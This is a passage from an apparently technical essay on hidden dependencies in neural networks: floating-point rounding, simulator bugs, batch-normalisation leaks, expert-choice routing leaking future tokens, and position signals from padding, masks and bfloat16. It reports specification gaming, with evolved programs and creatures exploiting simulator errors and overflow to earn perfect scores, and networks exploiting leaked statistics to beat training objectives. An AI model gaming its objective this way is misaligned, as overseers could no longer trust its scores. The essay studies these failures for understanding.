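The result is possible partly because there are finitely many inputs. Float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so a function of one input in that range amounts to a table with 2.1 billion rows. The network still needs a way to treat rows differently. On exact numbers, an affine function of one variable gives either a different output for every input or the same output for all of them. Rounding can merge some inputs and keep others apart, as in Murphy's staircase, where every number between 0.0625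 and 0.1875 becomes 0.125.

The proof uses this merging to build a threshold. For any number z, Hwang and colleagues construct layers that send every input up to z to one value and every input above z to another. Further layers turn these two values into a fixed constant K and zero. Combining a lower and an upper threshold for each input produces a network that outputs K inside a chosen box of inputs and zero outside it. Combining boxes extends this to any set of inputs.

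The last step builds the target function by adding up levels. Suppose the function takes only the values 0, 1 and 3. The network can then start from 0, add 1 if the function's value is at least 1, and add another 2 if it is at least 3. It has a detector for each of these two sets of inputs and adds their weighted outputs. In general, there is a level for every floating-point number up to the function's maximum, and the proof chooses the weights so that rounding brings the running total exactly to each level.

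The full theorem is stronger because it also covers interval analysis, which carries a lower and an upper bound through a network to find the range of its possible outputs. For the networks in the proof, the resulting bounds are exactly the smallest and largest values of f̂ on any box of inputs. Hwang and colleagues perform this analysis with rounded operations, so it includes the effect of rounding, which a description in exact numbers leaves out.

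A second theorem extends the result from networks to programs. Hwang and colleagues prove that programs using only floating-point addition and multiplication, with no loops or "if" statements, can reproduce any floating-point program that eventually halts, provided its inputs are finite. The inputs must be finite because neither addition nor multiplication can turn an infinite input into a finite number. Murphy had already found examples by computer search, including a fairly accurate approximation to x² made of 112,204 additions and multiplications by constants. Even the short expression x − 4096 − x + 4096, which is always zero in exact arithmetic, produces a square wave in half precision.

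None of this depends on flush to zero, because the number format in the theorem keeps subnormal numbers and ordinary rounding is sufficient. Foerster's network used flush to zero, a particularly simple consequence of finite precision. Enabling subnormal numbers would remove that effect but not others, such as rounding.

Hwang and colleagues assume that the computer adds the terms of each sum from left to right, but parallel hardware often uses other orders. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*. They proved that for any given order of addition, networks with the identity activation function can represent every function on nearly the whole range of the format, and that four layers are enough. The weights may depend on the order, so a network built for one machine might compute a different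 function on a machine that adds in another order.

On exact numbers, networks with the cosine function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. Park and colleagues also found that in float32, such a network cannot give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number if it must also handle inputs with magnitudes up to about 67 million, because the cosine is so flat near zero that its rounded values there are identical. The theory of exact networks is therefore wrong about floating-point networks both when it rules out the identity function and when it allows the cosine.

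### What training finds

A theorem of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that the network would be a practical size. The construction resembles a lookup table. For a fixed number of inputs, its depth is the same for every target function, so more complicated functions require wider layers. Two float32 inputs between −1 and 1 already have about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of values. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and Foerster's network had only 1,024 hidden units, so it must have learned something much simpler than a table of every possible image.

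In both experiments, a person also arranged the conditions in which rounding became useful. Foerster divided the activations by 2¹²⁵ to bring them near 10⁻³⁸, at the edge of the number format's range. Murphy chose a function that repeats the same small error 500 times, and measured its slope for the training program. Ordinary networks don't have activations that small or multiply by almost 1 hundreds of times in succession. This is consistent with Murray's finding that rounding made no practical difference in ordinary image classifiers.

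The results are still a good reason not to infer what a network computes from its list of operations alone. An analyst who saw only Foerster's code could prove that the network is affine, but the proof would hold only in exact arithmetic. How likely such a mistake is in practice depends on the number format and the training method. Coarser formats bring rounding closer to the normal range of activations. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 fraction bits, rounding can affect how a language model tracks word positions. Training methods that score the running program, such as evolution strategies, can reward an arithmetic effect that backpropagation would ignore.

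### Creatures that drew energy from simulation errors

Artificial evolution in physics simulators has produced unintended examples. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. In one set of runs, he scored them on swimming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

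The energy came from Euler's method, a simple way of simulating motion in short steps of time. The method calculates each object's speed and acceleration at the start of a step and treats them as constant until the end. For an object of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness k, with position x, speed v and a time step h, the update is

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hkx

A real spring without friction conserves its energy, ½v² + ½kx². Substituting the new values shows that each simulated step multiplies this energy by 1 + kh². If kh² is 0.0001, as for a slow oscillation, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which is easy to overlook. If the object oscillates twenty times as fast, kh² is 0.04 and the energy doubles in about 18 steps. These errors were harmless in the slow movements Sims expected, but evolution favoured bodies that moved fast enough to benefit from them.

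Unlike rounding error, this error would occur even on a computer with exact numbers, but the mistake in the analysis is similar. Someone who explained the swimmers by the laws of motion would be describing the system the programmer meant to simulate, and would find no source for the extra energy. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak in, including round-off errors.

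Jumping creatures exploited a different fault. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims corrected these faults, other creatures evolved that moved in physically possible ways, which shows that evolution could do without the errors. The later runs don't measure how well the original swimmers would have moved in a corrected simulator, but creatures that depended on free energy would very likely have been slower.

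Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their bottom cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robot vibrated across the ground. The number of cells affected the robot's movement by changing the length of the time step, which cannot happen with a physical robot. The researchers prevented this by setting a larger minimum size, changing how the time step was calculated and adding damping at the ground.

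In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving a program to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Some evolved programs produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. The collection calls this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point arithmetic returns infinity when it overflows, so the wrap to zero probably happened in an integer or during a conversion. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately for a problem that should have taken many generations. After finding no bug in the evolutionary program, he looked for one in the simulator.

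## Networks that read other examples or later words through shared statistics

Foerster's linear network processed each image separately, so an analyst could at least be sure of its inputs. In many networks, some operations use numbers computed from a whole group of examples or a whole stretch of text, and a graph drawn for one image or one word leaves these dependencies out. Researchers have found networks relying on them in two settings. In one, batch normalisation connects images that a network is supposed to compare. In the other, parts of a language model choose which words to process, and later words affect the choice.

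### How a batch connects its examples

Training programs process examples in batches, perhaps 256 images at a time, and adjust the weights after each batch. Batch normalisation replaces each activation x with

y = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that activation over the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a batch of 32, raising one image's activation by 3.2 raises the mean by 0.1, which shifts the output for every other image. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, point out that most other operations in a deep network process each example independently.

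This connection normally exists only during training. A finished network may receive a single image, so the software replaces the batch's statistics with fixed ones estimated from the training data. In that mode, an analyst can graph the computation for one image without missing any influence from other images. But the graph won't explain why training produced the network's weights if training relied on the other images.

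Wu and Johnson repeated an earlier experiment that shows such reliance in an extreme form. They trained an image classifier on batches of 32 images, two from each of 16 classes. Each image therefore had a partner with the same label, which left traces in the batch statistics. The classifier predicted well on test batches that had the same composition and were normalised by their own statistics, but it showed severe overfitting on random batches or with fixed statistics. Its weights were the same in each test, so the difference came from the statistics. The remedy is to normalise over groups of 16 images, each from a different class.

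### Matching two crops of one picture

Nobody would build such batches by accident, but contrastive learning, which trains an image network without labels, creates a similar pattern. The program takes two random crops of each picture and trains the network to give them similar vectors, and to give crops of other pictures different ones. Researchers use this matching task only to get vectors that are useful for other purposes, such as classification.

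He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced a version called MoCo. One encoder turns a crop into a vector q, the query. A second encoder turns other crops into vectors called keys. For each query, training minimises

L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

where k₊ is the key from the same picture, the sum runs over all the keys including k₊, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when q is much more similar to k₊ than to the other keys, which MoCo takes from earlier batches.

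With ordinary batch normalisation, MoCo quickly reached a low loss but did not learn good representations. Kaiming He and colleagues trained it on eight GPUs, each of which separately normalised 32 of the batch's 256 pictures. On each GPU, the query encoder received one crop of each picture and the key encoder received the other, so the two encoders' batch statistics were nearly the same.

Those statistics can reveal which crops come from the same picture. Suppose an activation has the values 0, 4, 6 and 10 for crops of four pictures, and that the 0 belongs to picture A. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 3.61, so A's normalised value is −1.39. For the other crops of the same pictures, the values are 0, 5, 5 and 10, and A's value becomes −1.41. An unrelated picture B also has the value 0, but its group has the values 0, 1, 1 and 10, so B's becomes −0.74. The activation was the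 same for A and B before normalisation, but afterwards A's two crops have similar values and B's differs, because B was grouped with crops that had different values. Only one key comes from the query's own group, and it is the correct match, so a network that can recognise the group can find the match without identifying what the picture shows.

He and colleagues solved the problem by shuffling the pictures before distributing them among the GPUs for the key encoder, then restoring the order afterwards. They left the query encoder's order unchanged, so a query and its matching key received statistics from different groups of pictures.

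He and colleagues wrote only that leaked information was "possibly" the cause of the failure. The shuffling result makes this explanation much more likely, because shuffling changes only which pictures share statistics and leaves the architecture, loss, pictures and batch normalisation the same. Without shuffling, accuracy on the matching task soon passed 99.9 per cent, while a simple classifier that used the network's vectors became less accurate. A variant that stores old keys in a memory bank did not have the problem even without shuffling, because its matching keys came from earlier batches and so had different statistics. These comparisons are good evidence that the network relied on the leaked information, but they don't show how it extracted the group's signature.

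The version with the leak was almost perfect at the training task, so an analyst who judged the network by that task would have preferred it. Only the classification test, where the leaked information didn't help, showed that something was wrong.

### Pooled statistics and layer normalisation

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, dealt with the same leak in their method, SimCLR, by pooling the mean and variance over all processor cores. SimCLR compares each crop with all the others in the batch, and both crops of a picture are on the same core. In one setup, 128 cores shared 4,096 pictures, so each core held 64 of the 8,192 crops. If each core had used its own statistics, those statistics could have narrowed the search for a crop's match from 8,191 candidates to 63. Pooled statistics are the same for every crop,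 so they cannot favour any candidate.

Pooling makes the connection between the crops useless for the matching task but does not remove it, since each output now depends on every crop in the batch. Shuffling similarly leaves the omitted channel in place but stops the network from benefiting from it.

Layer normalisation removes the connection entirely, because it uses statistics from only one activation vector. Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) chose it for a method called CPC in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. CPC cuts a picture into overlapping patches, encodes each one separately, and predicts the vectors of lower patches from those above. A mask keeps the lower patches out of the input to the prediction. They found that batch normalisation harmed large models, and hypothesised that its statistics linked the patches and let the network get around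 the mask. This link is more direct than the one in MoCo, because the patch to be predicted can contribute to the mean that normalises the patches above it.

Accuracy rose by about 2 per cent with layer normalisation. This is weaker evidence of a leak than the shuffling result, because layer normalisation also rescales the activations differently, which alone could affect training.

*Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) describes a version of CPC for speech, which predicts later parts of a recording from earlier ones. The paper reports that batch statistics leaked information between past and future, which made the task trivial and the training unstable. The remedy was again a normalisation that did not share statistics across the sequence.

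Leaks of this kind also occur in supervised training. Mask R-CNN, a program that finds objects in pictures, first proposes regions and then classifies them. If each GPU handles one picture, all the regions it normalises together come from that picture and contain information about each other. Wu and Johnson measured average precision, a detection score out of 100, using fixed statistics at test time. The program scored 30.7 when trained with one picture per GPU and 40.1 with two. Shuffling the regions among GPUs during training raised the one-picture score to 41.7, and pooling the statistics instead gave the same result. Testing the unshuffled two-picture version with batch statistics, which made the leaked information available again, raised its score from 40.1 to 41.3.

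### The dispute over BYOL

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether batch normalisation was helping DeepMind's BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent"), which was not supposed to compare different pictures. BYOL uses only pairs of crops from the same picture. An online network receives one crop and a target network receives the other. A small additional network, the predictor, predicts the target's vector from the online network's, and training rewards agreement between the prediction and the target's vector. The target's weights are a moving average of the online network's weights.

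A network that gave every picture the same vector would achieve perfect agreement but learn nothing, an outcome called collapse. Methods such as MoCo avoid collapse by pushing the vectors of different pictures apart. BYOL's loss has no term that does this, so it was unclear why BYOL did not collapse.

Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht proposed an answer in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a post on the website of an AI company. They had reused code from MoCo and accidentally left out batch normalisation in the small networks that follow the encoder, the projector and the predictor. Their version of BYOL did no better than an untrained network. They then compared several variants after ten passes through STL-10, a collection of photographs:

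| Normalisation in the projector and predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in both | 57.7% |
| Batch normalisation in the projector only | 55.3% |
| Batch normalisation in the predictor only | 48.0% |
| Layer normalisation in both | 29.4% |
| None | 28.3% |
| Untrained network | 28.8% |

Without batch normalisation, the network collapsed, and the vectors of different pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With batch normalisation, the similarity was 0.88 for matching crops and 0.27 for different pictures. Fetterman and Albrecht argued that batch normalisation subtracts whatever the pictures in a batch have in common, so BYOL in effect compared each picture with the average of the others. The failure of layer normalisation suggested that the other pictures mattered, not just the rescaling.

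Imbue's *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with 'Bootstrap Your Own Latent'"* (2020) complicates this account by describing networks with no batch normalisation anywhere that sometimes recovered from collapse. One, trained with a penalty on large weights, recovered after about 100 passes through the data and eventually reached 56 per cent. Another recovered quickly with the optimiser that BYOL's developers had used, but not when Fetterman and Albrecht halved the learning rate. They concluded that batch normalisation was the most robust protection against collapse, though not the only one.

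Testing the claim required removing batch statistics altogether. MoCo's shuffling would not have been enough, because it replaces one random group of pictures with another, and a comparison with the average picture would work about as well with either.

In *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020), Richemond, Grill and colleagues, including several of BYOL's developers, confirmed that BYOL learned nothing without batch normalisation. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among the 1,000 classes. But they suspected that poor starting weights were the cause. Badly scaled weights make any deep network hard to train, and the problem affects BYOL twice because its own outputs also serve as its targets.

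To test this, they measured the batch statistics once before training, used them to set the initial values of an adjustable scale and offset in each layer, and then removed batch normalisation. The network began with well-scaled activations, but no picture could affect another during training. It reached 65.7 per cent, so BYOL can avoid collapse without a hidden comparison between pictures.

Standard BYOL reached 74.3 per cent, and the hidden comparison might still have explained the gap. Richemond and colleagues therefore tried group normalisation, which uses statistics from groups of activations within one picture, and weight standardisation, which rescales the weights. This version reached 73.9 per cent, although they also changed the learning rate and some other settings. Neither technique can carry information between pictures, so BYOL can perform almost as well without that information.

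Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that batch normalisation is also not enough to prevent collapse. Their simplified version of BYOL gives both crops to the same encoder. When calculating weight changes, the program treats one of the two vectors as a constant, a step called stop-gradient. The network reached 67.7 per cent on ImageNet with this step, but when they removed it and kept batch normalisation the same, the network collapsed and scored 0.1 per cent.

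Batch normalisation can magnify small differences between pictures, but it can't create differences where there are none. If an activation x is identical for every picture, it equals the mean μ, so x − μ is 0 for all of them and the output is constant too. Collapse is therefore still possible, although Imbue states that batch normalisation makes it impossible.

Chen and He also removed batch normalisation from the layers after the encoder and still got 34.6 per cent, without collapse. But the encoder kept its own batch normalisation, which could still have connected the pictures. Richemond and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence because they removed every such connection.

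Richemond and colleagues' results refute the claim that BYOL needs the hidden comparison, but they leave open how much the original network relied on it. The original, trained with batch normalisation, may have benefited from the other pictures even though the new, differently normalised networks reached almost the same accuracy by other means. In Thompson's chip, by contrast, clamping a grey cell tested the same circuit that had evolved with that cell active.

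### Experts that choose their words

A similar dependence can connect the words of a single text. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, which replaces each ordinary MLP with several smaller MLPs called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the experts, so the model can have many more weights without doing more computation for each token.

The router usually sends each token to the experts for which that token scores highest. Some experts then receive too many tokens and others too few, which wastes weights and hardware. In expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens from a pool, the ones that score highest for it. All experts therefore do the same amount of work.

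Expert choice causes a problem when the model is learning to predict each token from the ones before it. During training the whole text is present, and a mask in the attention heads blocks every path from later tokens to earlier ones. A standard graph of a transformer contains no other path between positions, because an MLP reads only the token at its own position. But with expert choice, whether an expert processes a token can depend on the tokens that come after it, because they compete for the same limited places.

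Suppose an expert processes whichever of two tokens scores higher, and the first scores 0.6. The expert processes the first token if the second scores 0.4, but not if the second scores 0.8. Whether the expert processed the first token therefore reveals something about the second, which the model is supposed to predict.

### How much a routing pattern can carry

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could leak in this way. They were proposing a rival method that balances the experts using only data from earlier batches.

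Let T be the number of tokens, N the number of experts and K the average number of experts that process each token. Each expert then takes a fraction R = K/N of the tokens, or m = RT of them. It can choose them in C(T, m) ways, where C(T, m) is the number of different sets of m items among T. All N experts together have C(T, m)ᴺ possible patterns. Since a choice among M possibilities can carry log₂ M bits, the most that one layer's routing can carry is

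I = (N/T) log₂ C(T, m) bits per token

A simpler expression gives a lower estimate of this maximum. By definition,

C(T, m) = T(T − 1)…(T − m + 1) / m!

The numerator has m factors, each greater than T − m, and m! is at most mᵐ. So C(T, m) is greater than ((T − m)/m)ᵐ, which equals ((1 − R)/R)ᴿᵀ. Substituting this into the formula for I gives

I > NR log₂((1 − R)/R) = K log₂((1 − R)/R)

Wang and colleagues apply this to a model with nine such layers, each with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token. R is then 1/8 and (1 − R)/R is 7. One layer can carry more than 2 log₂ 7, or 5.61, bits per token, and nine layers can carry more than 50.5, which confirms their figure of over 50. For long texts, the exact formula gives about 8.7 bits per layer, or 78 for all nine. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the routing pattern has enough capacity to specify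 the next token completely.

But this is the most that could leak, and the actual amount may be much smaller. The calculation counts every possible pattern of selections, including the part of each selection that depends only on the token itself or on earlier tokens. If a token's score is so high that its expert would always select it, the selection carries no information about later tokens.

### A loss that fell too far

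To test whether a model learns to use the leak, Wang and colleagues trained one with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They varied the size of the chunk of tokens from which the experts chose. The training texts were 2,048 tokens long, so a chunk of 8,192 tokens covered four texts and a chunk of 512 covered a quarter of one. In a smaller chunk, each token competes with fewer others, most of them nearby, so a nearby later token has more influence on whether an expert selects the earlier one.

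With chunks of 512 tokens, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 10 per cent lower than with the larger chunks. This improvement was suspicious because the only difference was how many tokens competed for each place.

Wang and colleagues then shuffled the tokens within the batch before dividing them into chunks. Each token still competed with 511 others, but these came from all over the batch and rarely included the tokens that followed it. The improvement went away, though they describe the drop as "mitigated" in their text and as eliminated in the caption to their graph.

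As with MoCo, shuffling is informative because it changes so little. If small chunks had improved training for an unrelated reason, such as adding useful randomness, the improvement should have survived shuffling. Instead, it depended on tokens competing with their own neighbours, as expected if the model was using information from later tokens. Such an advantage disappears when the model generates new text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

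The experiment doesn't show that larger chunks are free of leakage. Wang and colleagues used chunks of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens as the baseline, so they would not have noticed a small benefit from later tokens in those chunks.

### Finite precision as a limit

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the size of the chunk matters. It defines the leak as the smallest amount of advance information that would let a program reproduce every selection while reading the tokens in order. For one expert, a single number is enough, namely the cutoff, which is the lowest score that the expert accepts. Given the cutoff, a program can use each token's score alone to determine whether the expert selects it.

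If the computer stores the cutoff in b bits, the leak is therefore at most b bits per expert, however long the text is. The proof doesn't cover ties, which are common in coarse number formats. But if the software breaks ties by position, the program needs only one more number, the position of the last tied token accepted.

For the nine-layer model with 16 experts per layer, this result gives a much lower limit than 50 bits per token. With 16-bit cutoffs and no ties, the whole pool can leak at most 9 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 bits. That is 4.5 bits per token for a pool of 512 tokens, 1.1 for 2,048 and 0.3 for 8,192. The per-token limit falls as the pool grows, which fits the finding that only the smallest chunks produced an obvious drop in loss.

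The size of the drop is plausible too. The models in Wang and colleagues' main experiments had a loss of about 3 bits per token. If the 2-billion-weight model was similar, a 10 per cent drop would be about 0.3 bits per token, far below the capacity limit of 4.5 bits.

With unlimited precision, the larger estimate could be reached. Sun and colleagues prove this with a sequence in which each new score is halfway between the lowest score accepted so far and the highest one rejected. Earlier selections then don't help predict the next one, and every possible pattern corresponds to a different range of cutoffs. But the gap halves with each token. After 512 tokens it is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, while the smallest positive number in float32 is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Finite precision restricts the channel here, whereas in Foerster's network rounding error created a channel that exact arithmetic would not have had.

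An expert makes one yes-or-no decision per token, so its selections can carry at most N bits for N tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the leak when they write that it grows like N log N with unlimited precision.

Their own routing method avoids competition between tokens. Each expert keeps a running average of its cutoffs from past batches and accepts any token that scores above that average. During both training and use, this cutoff does not depend on the current text, so an analyst can include it in the graph as a constant.

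Sun and colleagues compared this method with expert choice in a model with 575 million weights. They trained the expert-choice versions with pools of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and tested them with fixed cutoffs so that later tokens could have no effect. With the largest pool, the loss barely changed, from 2.840 in training to 2.843 in testing. With the smallest, it rose from 2.874 to 2.910. Sun and colleagues attribute this rise to noise, because a cutoff from a small pool is a poor estimate of the long-run one. Losing access to later tokens could also cause it, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The smallest pool also had the highest training loss, so there was no sign of the suspicious improvement that Wang and colleagues saw with 512 tokens.

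Threshold routing reached a loss of 2.844, about as good as expert choice with large pools, but its training still had some dependence on the rest of the batch. Sun and colleagues used ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, because the running averages were not yet reliable. After that, they limited each expert to between half and one and a half times its target number of tokens per batch, to avoid running out of memory. When an expert reaches the upper limit, it drops some tokens, and whether it drops a particular one can depend on the other tokens in the batch. Experts rarely reached either limit, and the limits do not apply after training.

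## Position information from padding, masks and low-precision arithmetic

A network can also pick up absolute position (a pixel's location in an image or a word's number in a text), even if its design should prevent this. Convolutional networks, transformers without position encodings and rotary position encoding all make some of this information available when the program runs, though researchers have described them as insensitive to absolute position.

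Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small network trained to predict it from another network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but it may not affect the probed network's output. Even if it does, the network may not rely on it for its task.

### Zeros around an image

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum everywhere, so it should respond to a texture the same way wherever the texture appears. At the border, part of the filter would extend past the edge, so most networks surround the image with zeros. This zero padding also keeps the output the same size as the input.

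If a row of seven pixels that all have the value 1 is padded with a zero at each end, a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second layer with the same filter and padding outputs 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The original row was uniform, but the values now indicate how close each pixel is to an end, and this effect reaches one pixel further in with every layer.

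Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze the networks' weights and trained a probe with a single 3 × 3 layer and no padding to produce the same map for every image, such as one that brightens steadily from left to right. On new photographs, the correlation between the probe's output and this left-to-right map was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. A probe that received only the image scored 0.01. On plain white images, which contain no objects that could hint at position, the two networks' correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.99.

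Removing the padding from VGG16 while keeping its weights lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. Adding a two-pixel border of zeros to the probe given only the image raised its score from 0.01 to 0.40. Both results suggest that the zeros are an important source of position information. But removing padding also shrinks every layer's output. Without it, a 224-pixel image is reduced to a 2 × 2 map after VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, instead of 14 × 14. Some of the drop in correlation may come from this loss of detail.

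The evidence that networks rely on position information has the same problem. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to label every pixel with a type of object, both with and without padding. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1 per cent with padding and 12.3 per cent without. They also trained it to find the most eye-catching object in a picture, and its score on one test set was 0.78 with padding and 0.36 without. A very coarse final map would harm both tasks even if neither depended on absolute position.

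The probe's correlation was 0.98 for a network trained to label pixels, 0.97 for one trained to find eye-catching objects, and 0.74 for the classifier. Training on tasks where location matters seems to strengthen the position information, as one would expect if the network used it. In a follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues compared several ways of treating the border and found that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task.

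### Position from the causal mask

An attention head in a transformer compares the current word's query vector with the key vector of each word it can access. The product of the two vectors is a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of information from those words. None of these steps depends on word order, so designers usually add a position encoding. Language models also have a causal mask, which prevents the head from using words that come after the current one.

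The mask makes the number of readable words depend on position. Suppose a head weights all readable words equally, and reads a 1 from the first word and a 0 from every other word. Its output is 1/4 at the fourth word, 1/5 at the fifth and 1/500 at the 500th. The output is different at every position, but neighbouring values become harder to tell apart later in the text. The values at the 500th and 501st words differ by about four millionths.

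Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights and no position encoding. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with learned position encodings and 12.51 for the best encoding they tried. They also trained a probe on each layer to predict a word's position, from 0 to 1,023. Probes at the start of the network did no better than chance, but by the middle layers they were about as accurate as in the model with learned encodings. Predictions were less precise later in the text, as expected from the fractions above. The researchers conjectured that the model in effect counts the preceding words.

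Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that position is decodable even without training. They fed random vectors into a transformer with random weights. Attention in such a network is nearly uniform, so the output at position m is roughly an average of m random vectors, and it shrinks as m grows. Its variance is

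d²σ⁴ / m

where d is the length of the vectors and σ is the standard deviation of the inputs and weights. With d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance is about 0.094 at the first position and 0.00094 at the hundredth. A probe could recover positions from this network, although nobody had trained it to do anything. It had no task for which it could rely on the information, so a successful probe alone is no evidence of reliance.

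The mask can also make attention favour nearby words, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Behind RoPE*. Their simplest model has no weights, and its input vectors are unrelated and have length 1. After the first layer, each vector contains a little of every earlier one. On average, the fourth word's vector has the same dot product with each of the three before it. But later vectors are shorter because they average over more words, so normalisation scales them up more. As a result, the fourth word's second-layer logits with the first, second and third words are about 0.116, 0.133 and 0.145. An analyst who left out normalisation would miss this preference. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* describes an opposing effect, in which the mask increasingly biases attention towards the start of the text in deeper layers.

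Two of the experiments by Haviv and colleagues test whether the model uses the position information it acquires. In one, they shuffled all the words before a chosen word, and the model's loss on that word rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model does use this information. The result shows that word order matters, but a model can be sensitive to order without using absolute positions, and shuffled text is also unlike anything in its training.

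The other experiment is more convincing. It used models trained to fill in missing words, a task with no causal mask, so each position can attend in both directions. Perplexity was about 4 with position encodings and 147 without them. A model with neither an encoding nor a causal mask has no information about word order, and it fails. A model with only the mask does almost as well as one with an encoding. Language models without encodings therefore very probably rely on the mask for word order, whether or not they represent it as an absolute position.

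### Rotary position encoding and bfloat16

Most open language models now use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the word's position. At position i, pair number n turns by iθₙ, where θₙ = base^(−2n/d), d is the length of the vector and the base is typically 10,000. If Rᵢ stands for all the rotations at position i, the logit between a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

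A = (Rᵢq)ᵀ(Rⱼk) = qᵀRⱼ₋ᵢk

Turning both arrows by the same extra angle does not change the angle between them, so the logit depends only on the distance j − i. Adding 16 to every position number should not change the logit.

This equality can fail if the computer rounds the rotated vectors before multiplying them. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the largest relative error from rounding to bfloat16 as 2⁻⁸, about 0.4 per cent, which is 65,536 times the limit for float32. Suppose q and k are both (1, 0), each position adds a turn of 1 radian, and the words are at positions 0 and 1. The exact logit is 0.5403. The rotated key is (0.5403, 0.8415), which bfloat16 rounds to (0.5391, 0.8398), so the computed logit is 0.5391. At positions 16 and 17, the rotated vectors have different entries, which round differently, and the computed logit is 0.5395. The difference is only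 0.0004, but it would be 256 times as large, or about 0.1, if both vectors were 16 times as long.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found this effect in the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Their software rotated the vectors in float32, but their fast attention program required bfloat16 for the multiplication. They ran 50 texts of 4,096 tokens with different constants added to the position numbers, and totalled the changes in attention weights over all heads and layers. The attention weights changed with the constant in bfloat16, but not when the whole computation ran in float32. The effect was much smaller in a bfloat16 model with random weights, so training had amplified it.

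Most of the change was in the attention paid to the first token. Without that token, the others kept the relative property. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the first token's position number acts as an absolute position. They also suspect a link with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention from the rest of the text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found a strong sink at the first position of LLaMA-2-7B, even when another token replaced the usual start marker. A sink could dominate the measurements simply because they add up absolute changes in attention weight, and the weight on a token that receives almost no attention can't fall by much.

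Wang and colleagues also found that the discrepancy in the first token's logits, averaged over all queries, grew as the texts lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens. They attribute the growth to accumulating numerical errors. Because the causal mask prevents added tokens from affecting the logits of earlier ones, the increase must come mainly from the added tokens, whose logits with the first token change more.

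Later work supports the float32 result. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shifted the position numbers of 33 public language models. In float32, a shift of 256 lowered accuracy by up to 52 percentage points in models with absolute encodings. In models with RoPE or ALiBi, another relative encoding, accuracy changed by at most 0.03 percentage points.

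Bfloat16 can do more obvious damage if the program also computes the rotation in that format. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers, and near 100,000 only multiples of 512, so hundreds of neighbouring words can receive the same position number. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that a model trained for long texts kept dropping the last digit of numbers it had to recall, giving 741811 for 7418118. Computing the rotation in float32 solved the problem. Unlike the rounding in LLaMA-2-7B, which added position information that the formula excludes, this rounding removed information that the model needed.

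### Whether the rounding affects the task

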